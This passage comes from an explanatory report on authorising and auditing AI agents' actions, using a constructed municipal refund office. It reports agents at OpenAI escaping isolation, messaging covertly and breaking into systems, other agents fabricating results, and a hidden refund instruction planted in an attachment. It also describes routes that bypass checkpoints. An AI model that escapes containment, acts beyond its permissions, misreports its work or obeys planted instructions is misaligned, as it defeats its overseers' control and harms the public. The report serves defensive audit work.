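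Another assumption is that the agent is isolated, so it can affect the world, the records and any running tool only through actions the Airlock has accepted. If an agent could delete or send emails directly while an approved tool was reading the same mailbox, the tool's possible effects would depend on the agent. Someone would then have to model either that particular agent or everything any agent could do, and if the latter included a breach during every action, the Airlock could never approve one. With isolation, a single justification of the tools covers all agents. Ciliberto and colleagues propose running the agent in a sandbox with no access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials, and no network access except to the agent's model provider, if the contract allows it.

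So both theorems replace trust in the agent with strong requirements on its surroundings. For the refund office's grant rule, the simpler approach of David and colleagues is probably enough, because the checkpoint can look up the grant and add up the payments. Proofs from the agent become worthwhile when no simple check can determine whether an action is acceptable.

### Where proof and deployment part

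Both teams formalised their work in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, so mistakes in the mathematics are unlikely. The refund office could still go wrong in at least three ways, illustrated here with invented examples.

A payment can satisfy a rule and still have an effect that the model of an event leaves out. For example, a payment order has a free-text reference field, but the model includes only the payee and the amount. If an agent copies another resident's medical details into the reference, the payment satisfies the grant rule but sends private information out of the office.

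A checkpoint can correctly enforce a wrong rule. If the office's rule had limited only single payments, the checkpoint would have passed all five of the $180 payments in the earlier example. David and colleagues acknowledge that their contracts can't repair mistakes made by the people who write the contracts.

A proved guarantee can fail if the implementation is faulty. For example, two orders for $180 arrive together under the same $200 grant. The checkpoint processes them in parallel, finds for each that nothing has been spent under the grant yet, and approves both. The theorem assumes a monitor that takes events one at a time and counts each before judging the next, so it doesn't apply to the checkpoint the office installed.

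A sceptic could conclude that the proof moved the problem without solving it. Defenders reply that a conditional theorem at least gives testers a list of things to check. David and colleagues argue that operators can inspect which effects pass through the monitor, which disclosures the model includes, and which assumptions lie outside the proof. Ciliberto and colleagues want the parties to record who answers for each assumption. For the refund office, the list might look like this:

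| Assumption | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Every payment order reaches the checkpoint before the bank acts | A payment on the bank's list that the checkpoint never passed |
| The event matches the real action | A payment whose payee or amount differs from the order the checkpoint examined |
| A refused order has no effect | A payment that matches a refused order |
| The checkpoint follows its specification | A wrong verdict on simultaneous, repeated or malformed orders |
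| The rule expresses what the city wants | An order that the rule allows and the responsible official would reject |
| The model includes every effect that matters | Harm through a field or channel that the event leaves out |

The reply is convincing for the first four rows, because testers can examine one program and the routes to one bank account instead of guessing what an agent might do in response to endless possible inputs. The reply is much weaker for the last row, because nobody can list effects they haven't thought of.

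### An invariant and a test plan

A framework can also state such an assumption as a design principle and propose tests for the rest. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) presents AgentBound, whose central invariant is that every consequential action passes through an external checkpoint before it changes the target system. The checkpoint combines three judgements: whether the agent's permissions cover the action, whether the owner's signed rules allow it in the current circumstances, and what the target site has declared about the action's risks and reversibility. The checkpoint applies the strictest of the three, so a manager's approval can't authorise an action that the agent had no permission to take.

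Their proposed benchmark consists of scenarios that each fix an action, the relevant permissions and rules, and the correct verdict. The main measure of security is

escape rate = violations executed / total violations.

Testers can calculate it because they wrote the violations themselves and know how many there are. They would repeat each scenario with the permissions alone, with each of the other two sources of rules added separately, and with all three, to see what each contributes. The June 2026 paper leaves measurements to a later release, so it describes the design but doesn't show how well it performs.

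Even an escape rate of zero on these scenarios would leave the invariant untested. Each scenario gives the checkpoint an action to judge, and Kaul and colleagues treat any agent that can bypass the checkpoint as outside the system's boundary. If a refund agent had a second route to the bank, payments sent that way would not appear in the benchmark.

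## Checking that every decision was authorised

To check whether the refund office kept its promise of no silent AI authority, an auditor traces each payment from the account back to the permission for it. The auditor can do this because the office in this constructed example has two independent records, the bank's list of payments and the register of grants.

### Matching payments to grants

The auditor works through six steps:

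1. Take every payment in the period from the bank's list.
2. Find the grant for each payment in the register. This is easy if every payment order carries the number of its grant.
3. Check the issuer. A signed-in official who is entitled to approve refunds must have approved the grant. In the email case, Zhao's policy excludes grants that an agent obtains on its own behalf, and the refund office needs the same exclusion.
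4. Check the scope, payee and amount. The payment must be a refund, go to the person named in the grant, and stay within the maximum when added to everything already paid under that grant.
5. Check the timing. The approval must come before the payment, and the grant must still be in force when the money leaves. The register's own clock has to supply the time of approval, or an official could write a missing grant in June and date it in May.
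6. Sort the remaining payments by the check they failed.

In the constructed office, the bank lists 10,000 payments for May. Of these, 9,940 fall within a valid grant, 45 have a payee or amount that their grant doesn't cover, and 15 have no grant. If the register is complete, the 60 failures contradict the claim, even though 99.4 percent of the payments had valid authorisation.

The two kinds of failure need different repairs. The 45 payments refer to real grants, so the checkpoint may have compared the details wrongly, or somebody may have changed the orders after the checkpoint passed them. The other 15 are missing from the agents' log as well, which is a separate recording failure. Without the grant numbers on the orders, the auditor could not tell a payment to the wrong person from a payment that nobody approved.

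The register must also include every detail the rule depends on. An entry that reads only "refund approved" doesn't show whether the official agreed to $180 or $18.

### Silent authority without a malfunction

Ordinary settings and habits can lead an AI to act without real permission, even if nobody attacks it and every component works as designed. Some of these settings and habits leave behind a grant that looks valid, so the resulting payments are among the 9,940.

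An agent that runs under an existing account inherits all of that account's permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that retrieves documents for a summary, which should not give it the right to change them. In the refund office, if an agent that only reads receipts shared an account with the agent that orders payments, it could order payments too. An auditor can check for this before the system runs by comparing each agent's permissions with what its task requires.

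Automating that comparison is hard. Zhao reports results from CatchBench, a benchmark by the same research group, which scores methods for spotting agents with more privilege than they need. Scores run from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower them. On 1,187 agent configurations, a combination of five rules based on industry security guidance scored 0.654, while flagging every configuration scored 0.601. The rules' score ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 depending on where the configurations came from, so the average does little to predict how they would perform in a new office.

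Approval by timeout is easier to find. Suppose the office's software treats a request as approved if no official answers within 48 hours. In a busy week, it will then grant requests that no official has decided on. These show up in the register as approvals with no signed-in person, or as a cluster of approvals exactly 48 hours after the request. Haryanto's *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, a position paper without an implementation, proposes the opposite default. When an action exceeds the agent's mandate, automatic execution stops and the request goes to a named person with the agent's full justification.

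Grants that never expire cause problems more slowly. Suppose an official approves refunds to a landlord who overpays every month, then changes jobs. Two years later the agents are still paying, and each payment passes the matching test because the grant is technically in force. The auditor therefore has to check the register as well as the payments, looking for grants that have no end date or whose issuer no longer holds the post. In Haryanto's design every mandate has an expiry date, and an action also loses its clearance if the evidence behind it changes.

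An AI's advice can also become authority, although Bucci and Lu's definition excludes advice. If officials accept every recommendation, the AI is in effect making the decisions, even though officials sign them. A FedScoop opinion piece, *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, points out that a reviewer may lack the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system. The register would show no problem in such an office, so the auditor has to test the officials' decisions directly.

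### Permitted steps that add up to a violation

Matching payments one by one also misses violations that consist of several permitted steps. Suppose the constructed office requires a second official to approve any refund above $1,000. An agent handling a claim for $2,400 asks for three grants of $800, and one official approves them on different days. All three payments match their grants, but no second official sees the claim. To find the violation, the auditor has to group the payments by claim and apply the limit to the total.

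Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that many of the violations organisations worry about have this form. Reading a customer database is harmless and so is sending an external email, but an agent that does the first and then the second may be leaking the data. In another example, a bank separates its advisers from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent, whose answer may contain related information. Neither agent has broken a rule on its own, and nobody can detect the breach without looking at both agents' actions.

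They therefore want a policy engine outside the agents that judges each proposed action in light of the agent's previous steps. They formally define a policy as a function that takes the agent's identity, its previous steps, the proposed next step and the state of the organisation, and returns a probability that the next step would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case in which the function ignores the previous steps.

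The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, but its argument fits the theory of monitors. A rule about a sequence can still be a safety property, and a monitor that records the sequence can then enforce it. The refund checkpoint already tracks the total paid under each grant. The difficulty is knowing which other combinations to forbid. A probability is also more suitable for an organisation that wants to limit the expected cost of violations than for one that promised there would be no violations. The refund office needs a function that returns only 0 or 1 for the grant rule.

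*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes the same gap in current standards for delegated access. When a server issues a permission, these standards establish whether a program may act for a certain user on a certain resource. They don't restrict which permitted operations the program may combine, and the permission doesn't change based on what the program has already done.

### Authority that widens as agents delegate

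Agents often pass work to other agents. An official may authorise one agent, which gives part of the task to a second, which calls a third. Current standards can record the whole chain, but *Bounded Agents* stresses that recording a chain doesn't limit the authority passed along it. A perfect record might show that the receipt-reading agent received its task legitimately and also had the power to pay anyone.

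The usual remedy is attenuation: each agent can pass on only authority it holds, and ideally only what the subtask needs. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for systems of several agents, includes a version of this in which a model proposes extra restrictions at every handoff, but ordinary code sets the final limits. The code copies the sender's limits unchanged and adds the new ones. If the model proposes wider limits, the code discards and logs them. If the proposal is missing or malformed, the code keeps the inherited limits and requires confirmation before the action runs. The receiver's permitted actions are therefore always a subset of the sender's.

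*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) works through an example similar to the refund office. A government grievance system receives an attachment containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund of 5,000 rupees. The instruction passes through a summary, so the next agent can't tell that it came from the attachment rather than an official. That agent requests refund power for the action agent but doesn't hold that power itself, so the handoff code grants only the right to update records. The code also records which permission it removed and that the request originated in retrieved content, so an auditor can see that an outside instruction may have entered the chain.

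They then estimate how much such narrowing is worth. Let k be the number of handoffs and ε the probability, at each one, that an agent requests more authority than the sender has. If nothing stops these requests, the probability that the final action falls outside the original authority is

P = 1 − (1 − ε)^k.

If narrowing refuses a share d of the excessive requests, ε becomes ε(1 − d). If a checkpoint at the final action then refuses a share q of what remains, the result is

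P = [1 − (1 − ε(1 − d))^k] × (1 − q).

With ε at 8 percent, d at 95 percent and q at 90 percent, a task with eight handoffs ends outside its authority 48.7 percent of the time with no controls. Narrowing reduces this to 3.16 percent, and adding the checkpoint reduces it to 0.32 percent. Results from a simulation of 20,000 tasks for each chain length were within 0.41 percentage points of those from the formulas.

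That agreement confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about real agents. Darapaneni and colleagues chose the three percentages themselves and call the results illustrative, not empirical. If narrowing caught only half of the excessive requests, the 3.16 percent would become about 28 percent. The formulas also treat each handoff as independent, but an attacker who controls the text entering the chain could cause excessive requests at several handoffs at once. They also use the same d for every handoff, although the handoff from a person to the first agent probably gets more scrutiny than one between two agents.

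Neither control affects drift, in which an agent reinterprets its task without exceeding its permissions. A refund agent with a $200 limit might treat a claim about a duplicate parking permit as a claim about a late fee, and pay $25 instead of $180. In the model, drift affects 34 percent of tasks with eight handoffs, or about 5 percent per handoff. Shortening the chain is the only measure in the model that reduces both drift and out-of-scope actions. Cutting eight handoffs to three would lower drift to about 14 percent and, without other controls, out-of-scope actions to 22.1 percent. Narrowing reduces out-of-scope actions far more than shortening the chain does.

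An auditor can also check afterwards whether an agent widened the scope of its actions without approval. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes grouping every action under the delegation that started it and recording which kinds of tool and action appear. The system would flag an agent that was asked to summarise quarterly sales but shared a file for the first time without new approval. The check doesn't require reading prompts or documents. It would not detect a refund agent that used its usual payment tool to pay the wrong resident, unless the system also monitored payees.

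Code can compare two lists of permitted tools, but it can't easily tell whether "help with this resident's claim" includes contacting her bank. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says it is unsettled how to describe a task's limits precisely enough for a machine while keeping them understandable to the person who sets them. It also warns that the agreement in favour of narrowing comes from a few early proposals.

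### From a click to permission for one action

Many agents ask their users to confirm an action by clicking a button. AIMS, the Internet Engineering Task Force's draft on agent identity, states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization", as quoted by Zhao. According to API Evangelist's summary, the agent must turn the confirmation into a real authorisation event before it accesses the protected resource. The draft builds on OAuth, a common standard under which a separate server issues permissions. That server can keep an independent record, whereas a click in the agent's window is recorded only in software that the agent's operator controls.

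AIMS replaced the IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* after a working group adopted that document. AIMS is a draft, so it imposes no legal duty. Zhao also finds a gap in the seven fields that AIMS requires, at a minimum, in audit records. They include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. If an office recorded only those fields, it could show that an agent asked to make a payment, but the auditor couldn't check the payee and amount.

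Even a proper authorisation can be out of date by the time the agent uses it. The official may have approved an earlier version of the order, the rules may have changed, or a receipt may have proved invalid. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with EBL-Core, a specification for the last step before a proposed action is executed. Wu works for Chengdu Havenlon, a security company.

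EBL-Core begins once somebody has turned an authenticated instruction into a structured statement of what the agent may do. The agent must then submit one complete action with every detail fixed, such as the payee, amount and account for a refund. The system checks the action against the statement, a root policy that nobody can override in daily operation, and an operational policy that can add restrictions but not remove any. It also checks the required evidence and refuses the action if any of it is missing, expired, conflicting or unknown.

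The outcome goes into a record called an Execution Release Contract, which binds the decision to the exact action, the policy versions and the evidence. The record doesn't itself authorise anything. If the decision was to allow the action, the system may issue a separate execution grant, which works once, for that action only. If the agent changes the amount from $180 to $190, that is a different action and needs a new decision. The check, the use of the grant and the protected change must happen as a single step, so that nothing can change between them.

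In the earlier example, two orders for $180 arrive together under a $200 grant. Single use would block one of them if both depended on the same execution grant. If they had separate execution grants, the system would still need a shared running total to enforce the $200 limit. Wu and colleagues tested single use on a small implementation for financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use one grant arrived at the same time, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, an attempt to use a grant competed with an attempt to revoke it, and every trial ended in a valid state. The implementation also gave the specified result in 34 fixed test cases and 15 further checks. However, it kept its grants in the memory of one program, so the tests provide little evidence about a bank's systems.

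The specification is unusually explicit about what it doesn't establish:

- that the structured statement captures what the person really wanted;
- that the evidence is true;
- that every action passes through the system, or that nobody can bypass it;
- that the component carrying out the action does what the grant describes;
- that the action has the right result in the outside world.

In the refund office, a valid execution grant for $180 could therefore be based on a forged receipt. The bank's list would show whether the $180 went to the right person, so the auditor still has to match payments after they happen.

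### Whether the approval was real

A grant can pass every check described so far even if the official approved it without looking at it. Automation bias, the uncritical trust in a machine's output, makes this more likely. Kaptein and colleagues also worry that reviewers with too much text to read and too little time will approve whatever they are given. Neither they nor Zhao measured how often this happens.

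The share of requests that officials approve is the obvious figure to collect, but it reveals surprisingly little. Let f be the share of requests that are faulty, a the share of sound requests that an official approves, and b the share of faulty requests that the official approves. Then the share of approved requests that are faulty is

fb / [fb + (1 − f)a].

Suppose 2 percent of requests in the constructed office are faulty, and two officials each approve 99 percent of the sound ones. The careless official also approves 90 percent of the faulty requests, while the careful one approves 10 percent. Their overall approval rates are similar, at 98.8 and 97.2 percent. But 1.8 percent of the careless official's approvals are faulty, close to the 2 percent there would be if nobody checked, compared with 0.2 percent of the careful official's.

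The auditor therefore needs to measure b. Testers can plant faulty requests in the officials' queue, such as a claim whose receipt names a different resident, and count how many the officials approve. Someone later in the process must stop the resulting payments, and the officials must not be able to recognise the planted requests. To separate automation bias from ordinary carelessness, testers can show the planted claims to half the officials with the AI's recommendation and to the other half without it. If officials approve many more faulty claims when the AI recommends them, they are relying on the recommendation instead of their own judgement. The same comparison tests advice that officials always follow.

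Checking how quickly officials approve claims is easier than planting test requests. If the register shows that an official approved 60 claims in five minutes, each with several pages of receipts, that is reason enough to doubt the approvals. Slow approvals are weaker evidence of careful checking, since the official may have been doing something else.

In the constructed example, the office makes nearly 500 payments a day, and approving them one at a time, at two minutes each, would take about 16 hours of officials' time. The office could hire more officials or let them hurry, but hurrying leads to rubber-stamping. The batch approval that Zhao accepts would save most of that time, and an auditor could still check each payment against the batch. For refunds, the official might approve a list of 200 payees, with a maximum for each and an expiry date for the whole list.

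Batches have their own weakness, because a careless approval releases 200 payments instead of one. If an agent drew up the list, the official may only be confirming the agent's choices. Checking a sample gives only limited protection. If ten of the 200 entries are faulty and the official examines 20 at random, there is about a one in three chance that the sample contains none of the ten.

Darapaneni and colleagues would require human review according to whether an action can be undone. They count payments as irreversible and want someone to review them first, noting that even a reversed refund "has still been received". Batch approval can meet that requirement if the official actually examines the entries. The refund office could sensibly approve small, routine refunds in batches and large or unusual ones individually. A single-use execution grant can then tie each payment to its exact details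 without the official having to approve it again. Even individual approval can miss a violation, though. Kaptein and colleagues point out that the steps leading to the request may already contain one, or that someone may have manipulated the agent into making the request through steps that are harmless individually but together amount to a violation.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require some attention to these problems. As Zhao summarises it, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limitations and remain aware of automation bias. A log of confirmations is not evidence of either, but results from planted requests would give some evidence of whether overseers remain aware of automation bias.

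The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and Kaptein and colleagues, writing in March, give that month. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the Act, citing delays in the technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. But Modulos, a company that sells AI governance software, reports that public authorities must bring their existing high-risk systems into compliance by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. Whether a particular agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or on the product that contains it.

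## Searching for actions that never reach the checkpoint

A checkpoint can check only the orders it receives, so the city could lose money even if the constructed refund office's checkpoint refused every order that lacks a grant. Suppose the office has a program that reissues failed payments by sending orders straight to the bank. An agent that can start this program can pay someone without the checkpoint receiving anything, and the checkpoint's statistics would still look perfect. The theorems of David and colleagues and of Ciliberto and colleagues don't rule this out, because both assume that no such route exists.

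Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026), in *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*, met the same limit when they tested agents that operate devices such as cameras. They wanted to know which written instructions a maintainer can delete once a newer model seems not to need them. When they kept only the instructions that agents needed to complete permitted tasks, four models carried out 265 of 432 forbidden actions in a simulated environment. With a checkpoint in front of the devices, the models carried out none. Zhan and colleagues point out that this result holds only for the cases they tested and puts no upper limit on unobserved bypasses. Records of actions that pass through the checkpoint look the same whether or not other actions bypassed it.

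The office therefore needs a separate audit of its routes:

1. List every agent and every tool it can use.
2. For each protected effect, list every route by which an agent could produce it.
3. Mark each route as covered, harmless or open.
4. Test the marks.
5. Close the open routes, and withdraw the guarantee for any that stay open.

### Finding the agents first

Oswal and Cadeddu divide the control of agents into five tasks. They put discovery, finding out which agents exist, first because identity checks, checkpoints and logs all depend on the agent's participation. An identity check needs an agent that presents a credential, and a checkpoint needs an agent that asks for permission. These controls can't detect an agent that does neither, and an uncontrolled agent is the least likely to make itself known.

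People can create such agents without bad intentions. Anyone who can call a model provider's service can create one, so few organisations have a reliable list of their agents. Oswal and Cadeddu expect that if a person has to register each agent before it starts, people will skip the step or run the agent somewhere else to avoid the delay. They also compared two agents that did the same job. The controlled one took several times as much code, and although most of that code was reusable, an employee with a deadline has a reason to leave the controls out.

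To find the missing agents, they propose comparing the code that creates agents, the servers that run them and the credentials issued to them. These sources ought to agree, so the useful results are the places where they don't. For example, suppose the constructed city has code for three refund agents and servers running three, but four credentials that can submit payments. The auditor should start with the fourth credential, which may belong to a trial that a contractor set up and forgot. Code for an agent that nobody runs is much less urgent.

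The list of routes should also include the control programs themselves. According to Oswal and Cadeddu, most products run their own internal jobs with broad privileges, outside the controls they provide to customers. Their company sends its internal agents through the same checkpoint as its customers' agents. In the refund office, the detector needs to read the payment records. If its account can also create payments, the detector belongs on the list.

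Refusals are another source of information. The company's product refuses any undefined type of action and records the attempt, so an operator can see what agents are trying to do. It keeps one row for each type of action, because an agent that retries endlessly could otherwise fill the table. This part is running, but it only records agents that send their actions to the checkpoint. The software that searches for unknown agents has been tested, but nothing in the product runs it. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore have a good argument for searching first, but no evidence of how many agents a search would find.

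They also admit that one of their components showed a ready status for fifty days while verifying nothing. A search for agents could fail in the same way, since a search that never ran would also find no unknown agents. The auditor can guard against this by setting up a harmless test agent that isn't on the official list and checking whether the search finds it.

### Listing the routes and testing the marks

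An auditor who starts from the agents' official tools will probably miss the reissue program, because nobody gave it to the agents as a payment tool. Starting from the effect is safer. For the refund office, the auditor would list the programs, accounts and people that can make money leave the refund account, then check which of those an agent can reach.

A route is covered if the checkpoint judges every action on it, or if something blocks agents from using it at all. It is harmless if it can't produce the protected effect. Otherwise it is open. A short inventory for the constructed office might look like this:

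| Route | Mark | How to test the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Payment order sent through the checkpoint | Covered | Send an order without a grant and confirm that the bank makes no payment |
| The bank's website for city staff | Covered, because the bank rejects agents' credentials | Try to sign in with each agent's credentials |
| Balance enquiry | Harmless | Compare the account before and after an enquiry |
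| Reissue program for failed payments | Open | Reissue a small payment to a test account and look for it in the checkpoint's log |

An action is harmless only with respect to a particular effect. A balance enquiry can't move money, but it could disclose financial information. If the office also protects that information, the auditor has to mark the enquiry again for disclosure.

The tests can mislead if they depend on the agent's cooperation. If a tester asks an agent to pay someone through the reissue program and the agent declines, the tester still doesn't know whether another agent could make the payment that way. Zhan and colleagues avoid this problem by separately recording what the model proposed, what the checkpoint decided and what effect an independent observer saw. Testers at the refund office can apply the same idea by sending the order themselves with the agent's credentials,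 then reading the bank's list instead of trusting the program's reply. Zhan and colleagues also tried their method on one real camera, where a program on another computer checked whether images arrived, without access to the model's proposal or the checkpoint's decision.

The city could close the route through the reissue program by removing the agents' access to it or by sending the program's orders through the checkpoint. Until then, the city can't claim that no payment avoids the checkpoint, even if no agent has ever used the program.

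### From 123 paths to 59

*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) is a rare public example of an inventory that led its author to withdraw a guarantee. It describes a checkpoint for agents that call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Son, an independent researcher, built the checkpoint into the kernel of an operating system called Anima OS. The kernel is the core of an operating system and has more privileges than ordinary programs. Many existing safety checks run inside the agent's own program, where the agent can bypass them. The agent cannot bypass a check in the kernel unless it has another way to reach the same resources.

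The first version of the paper claimed that agents had 123 paths to the system and that all were covered. For a revision in July 2026, Son rebuilt the program that lists the paths, and it found 59, which fall into three groups. The first is the fixed set of functions offered by the sandbox, the isolated environment in which agents run. The second is the registered tools that agents can call. The third is system calls, which are requests that an ordinary program makes directly to the kernel.

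| Group | All paths | Covered | Read-only | Touch no resource | Reach resources unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox functions | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Registered tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 59 | 43 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Son judges that the ten paths that are read-only or touch no resource need no check, but that the six unchecked paths do. Judging by their names, these six store and fetch data and send and receive messages, which are not minor functions. Son plans to put them behind the checkpoint later. For now, the revision narrows the claim of full coverage to the sandbox functions and the registered tools.

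Of the 49 paths that needed a check, 43 (88 percent) had one. That percentage is nearly useless as a measure of safety, because an agent needs only one unchecked path. The total number of paths doesn't measure thoroughness either, because it depends on what the author treats as a single path. The revision also doesn't explain how the first version arrived at 123.

The marks also rest on different kinds of evidence. For each of the 20 tools, the program submitted a trial call to the checkpoint for a verdict, without carrying out the call. This shows that the checkpoint can judge each tool, but not that a real call has to pass the checkpoint first. Son supports that second claim with an argument about how the code is organised. A smaller discrepancy is that the design description names only two read-only sandbox functions, while the count includes three. An auditor would want to see the third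 before accepting the mark.

Even on a covered path, the checkpoint can make the wrong decision. Governed MCP uses a language model to judge whether a call is dangerous. In a test with 101 calls, the checkpoint allowed 7 of the 37 dangerous ones and blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones. The office can't find such mistakes with a route inventory, so it has to test the checkpoint's decisions separately.

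Son designed the checkpoint, wrote the program that counted the paths and labelled the 101 test calls. No outside team has tried to get around the system, although Son plans a study with at least five external attackers. The six gaps Son reported are easy to believe, because an author has little reason to invent flaws in their own work. The count of 43 covered paths deserves more caution, because anyone who overlooks a path while designing a system may overlook it again while counting. The code is public, so other people could repeat the count.

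Son also lists what the argument leaves out, including flaws in the kernel, hardware tampering and information leaked through timing. The argument assumes that the software isolating the agents works correctly.

### When a no-bypass claim is justified

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, turn the requirement for an inventory into a formal condition. Their system, SpecHarness, converts an agent's written instructions into obligations that software can check. It may promise to prevent a forbidden action only if the action is closed. An action a is closed when the following holds for every route p available to the agent:

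if p can produce the same effect as a, then p goes through the authorisation for a, or the system denies p.

The condition concerns effects, so a route counts even if its designers never meant it for that purpose. The reissue program would keep refund payments from being closed. By definition, if the system refuses a closed action, the agent has no other available route to the same effect. But it is difficult to establish that the list of available routes is complete.

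Li and colleagues applied the condition to SkillsBench, a collection of 87 tasks in which agents use tools and produce files. They identified 250 hard obligations, mandatory requirements that SpecHarness can check reliably enough to block an agent. For 110 of them (44 percent), the relevant actions passed the audit of routes, so SpecHarness could claim to prevent breaches. For the other 140, the agent works in an isolated space and SpecHarness checks the result before accepting it. On a second benchmark, in which agents make decisions under written guidelines, no obligation qualified for prevention.

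The refund office couldn't use the weaker arrangement for payments. A wrong file can stay in an isolated folder until a program has inspected it, but once the bank has made a payment, the money is outside the city's control. The office therefore needs the checkpoint to cover every route to a payment.

Li and colleagues tested the candidate routes with 1,628 cases as part of the audit that decided which actions qualified, and found 11 bypasses. The bypasses don't correspond to particular obligations among the 140, because a single route can matter to several. The team excluded every route where they had found a bypass from the preventive claim and report that no unresolved bypass remained on the others.

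The test cases fell into eight kinds. All 11 bypasses came from four of these kinds, which had 748 cases and included tests of alternate and fallback routes. The other four kinds, with 880 cases, produced no bypasses. Testers who had run only those 880 cases could have accurately reported that they found no bypasses, but their report would have been badly misleading.

The exclusions also weaken the tests as evidence about the remaining routes. Those routes qualified partly because these cases had found nothing wrong with them, so the same cases were likely to find nothing afterwards. New tests by different people would be better evidence. Li and colleagues limit their claim to the routes in their audit and exclude undeclared external channels, compromised trusted components and effects that their system can't observe.

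### A boundary that failed in practice

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI crossed a boundary that the company was relying on to contain them. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. In most of its tests, it intended the agents to work separately and had not given them internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that isolated them, communicated without permission, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

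OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

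The agents communicated through a shared internal service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose. An inventory of official communication tools would have left it out. Starting from the effect, by looking for every place where one agent can leave something that another can read, might have identified the service.

OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage. The rebuild removed the messages, but by 8 July agents had found another way to communicate. An internal team had noticed some of the earlier activity in May, but the people who led the July repair didn't know what that activity meant. This was partly a failure of reporting. An inventory would at least have let the team record the open route where the people doing the repair would look.

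OpenAI also found that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. A refusal at any checkpoint can also leave an agent with a task it can't finish, so the refund office's testers should include claims that are valid but have no grant, and watch what the agents do after several refusals.

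The incident doesn't show how likely a refund agent is to do anything similar, because OpenAI was deliberately testing hacking ability with weaker safeguards than its public products have, and an unreleased research model did most of the damage. But a METR report from May 2026 had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some were escapes from test environments, while others involved different misconduct, such as fabricated results.

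### Narrowing the claim to the routes that were tested

An inventory contains only the routes that somebody thought of, and testing those routes can't show that the list is complete. It also can't rule out an unknown flaw in a component that the marks depend on, such as the software that isolates the agents, or cover a tool that someone installs the following week. An agent may also persuade an employee to make a payment, and a search for technical routes wouldn't find that.

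For payments, the auditor can also compare the bank's list with the orders the checkpoint passed. A payment without a matching order came by another route, unless the checkpoint failed to log it. To trace the 15 constructed May payments missing from the agents' log, the auditor would look first at the reissue program.

That comparison finds a route only after someone has used it, and only if an outsider records the effect. If an agent passed residents' medical details to a stranger, the city would have no equivalent of the bank's list and would have to rely much more on the inventory.

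The honest response is to claim only what the tests covered. With invented details, the refund office could publish this:

> On 30 April 2026, testers sent payment orders without a grant along every route marked as covered in version 2 of the route inventory, and no payment resulted. One listed route, the reissue program, remains open. The inventory is limited to the refund account and the agents the city knew of on that date.

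Anyone with access to the test system can check this statement by repeating the test. If one payment along a covered route succeeds, that route's mark is wrong. Finding an unlisted route wouldn't make the statement false, because the city never claimed that its list was complete, but the inventory would need a new version.

An operator could make any claim true by narrowing it enough. An office could leave its worst routes off the inventory, for example, and then report that every listed route was covered. The office therefore has to draw up the inventory before the tests begin and publish the open routes next to the covered ones, as Son did with the six unchecked paths. Someone other than the system's designers should also try to add routes to the inventory.

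A narrow claim is less useful to a resident than the original promise. She wants to know that nobody paid out public money without permission, regardless of which program sent the order. To assure her of that, the city still needs the broader claim about every payment from the account.

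## Checking that the record is complete

The refund office needs a complete record of payments to support the broader claim about every payment. A log is complete if it holds every event of its kind in the period. This is separate from integrity, which means that nobody has changed the log's entries since the agents wrote them. In the constructed office, the agents' log for May has integrity but is missing 15 payments.

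### What a seal can detect

Nian and colleagues grade a log's integrity on four levels: unprotected, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained and signed. A hash chain alone doesn't reveal that someone has removed the last few entries, because no later entry refers to them. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) simulated tampering with a chained log. The chain alone revealed 88.2 percent of cases, but adding a separate attestation of the latest hash revealed all 2,000. The refund office could get similar protection by sending the latest hash to internal audit every hour. It has to start early, though, because a signature added in June can't show that nobody altered the log in May.

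None of this reveals an event that the agents never logged. The 15 missing payments in the constructed office left no broken link, because the chain never included them. Zhao proved that a signed log alone can't support a claim about every action. The proof also applies to outside copies of the latest hash, because they protect only the entries the operator supplied.

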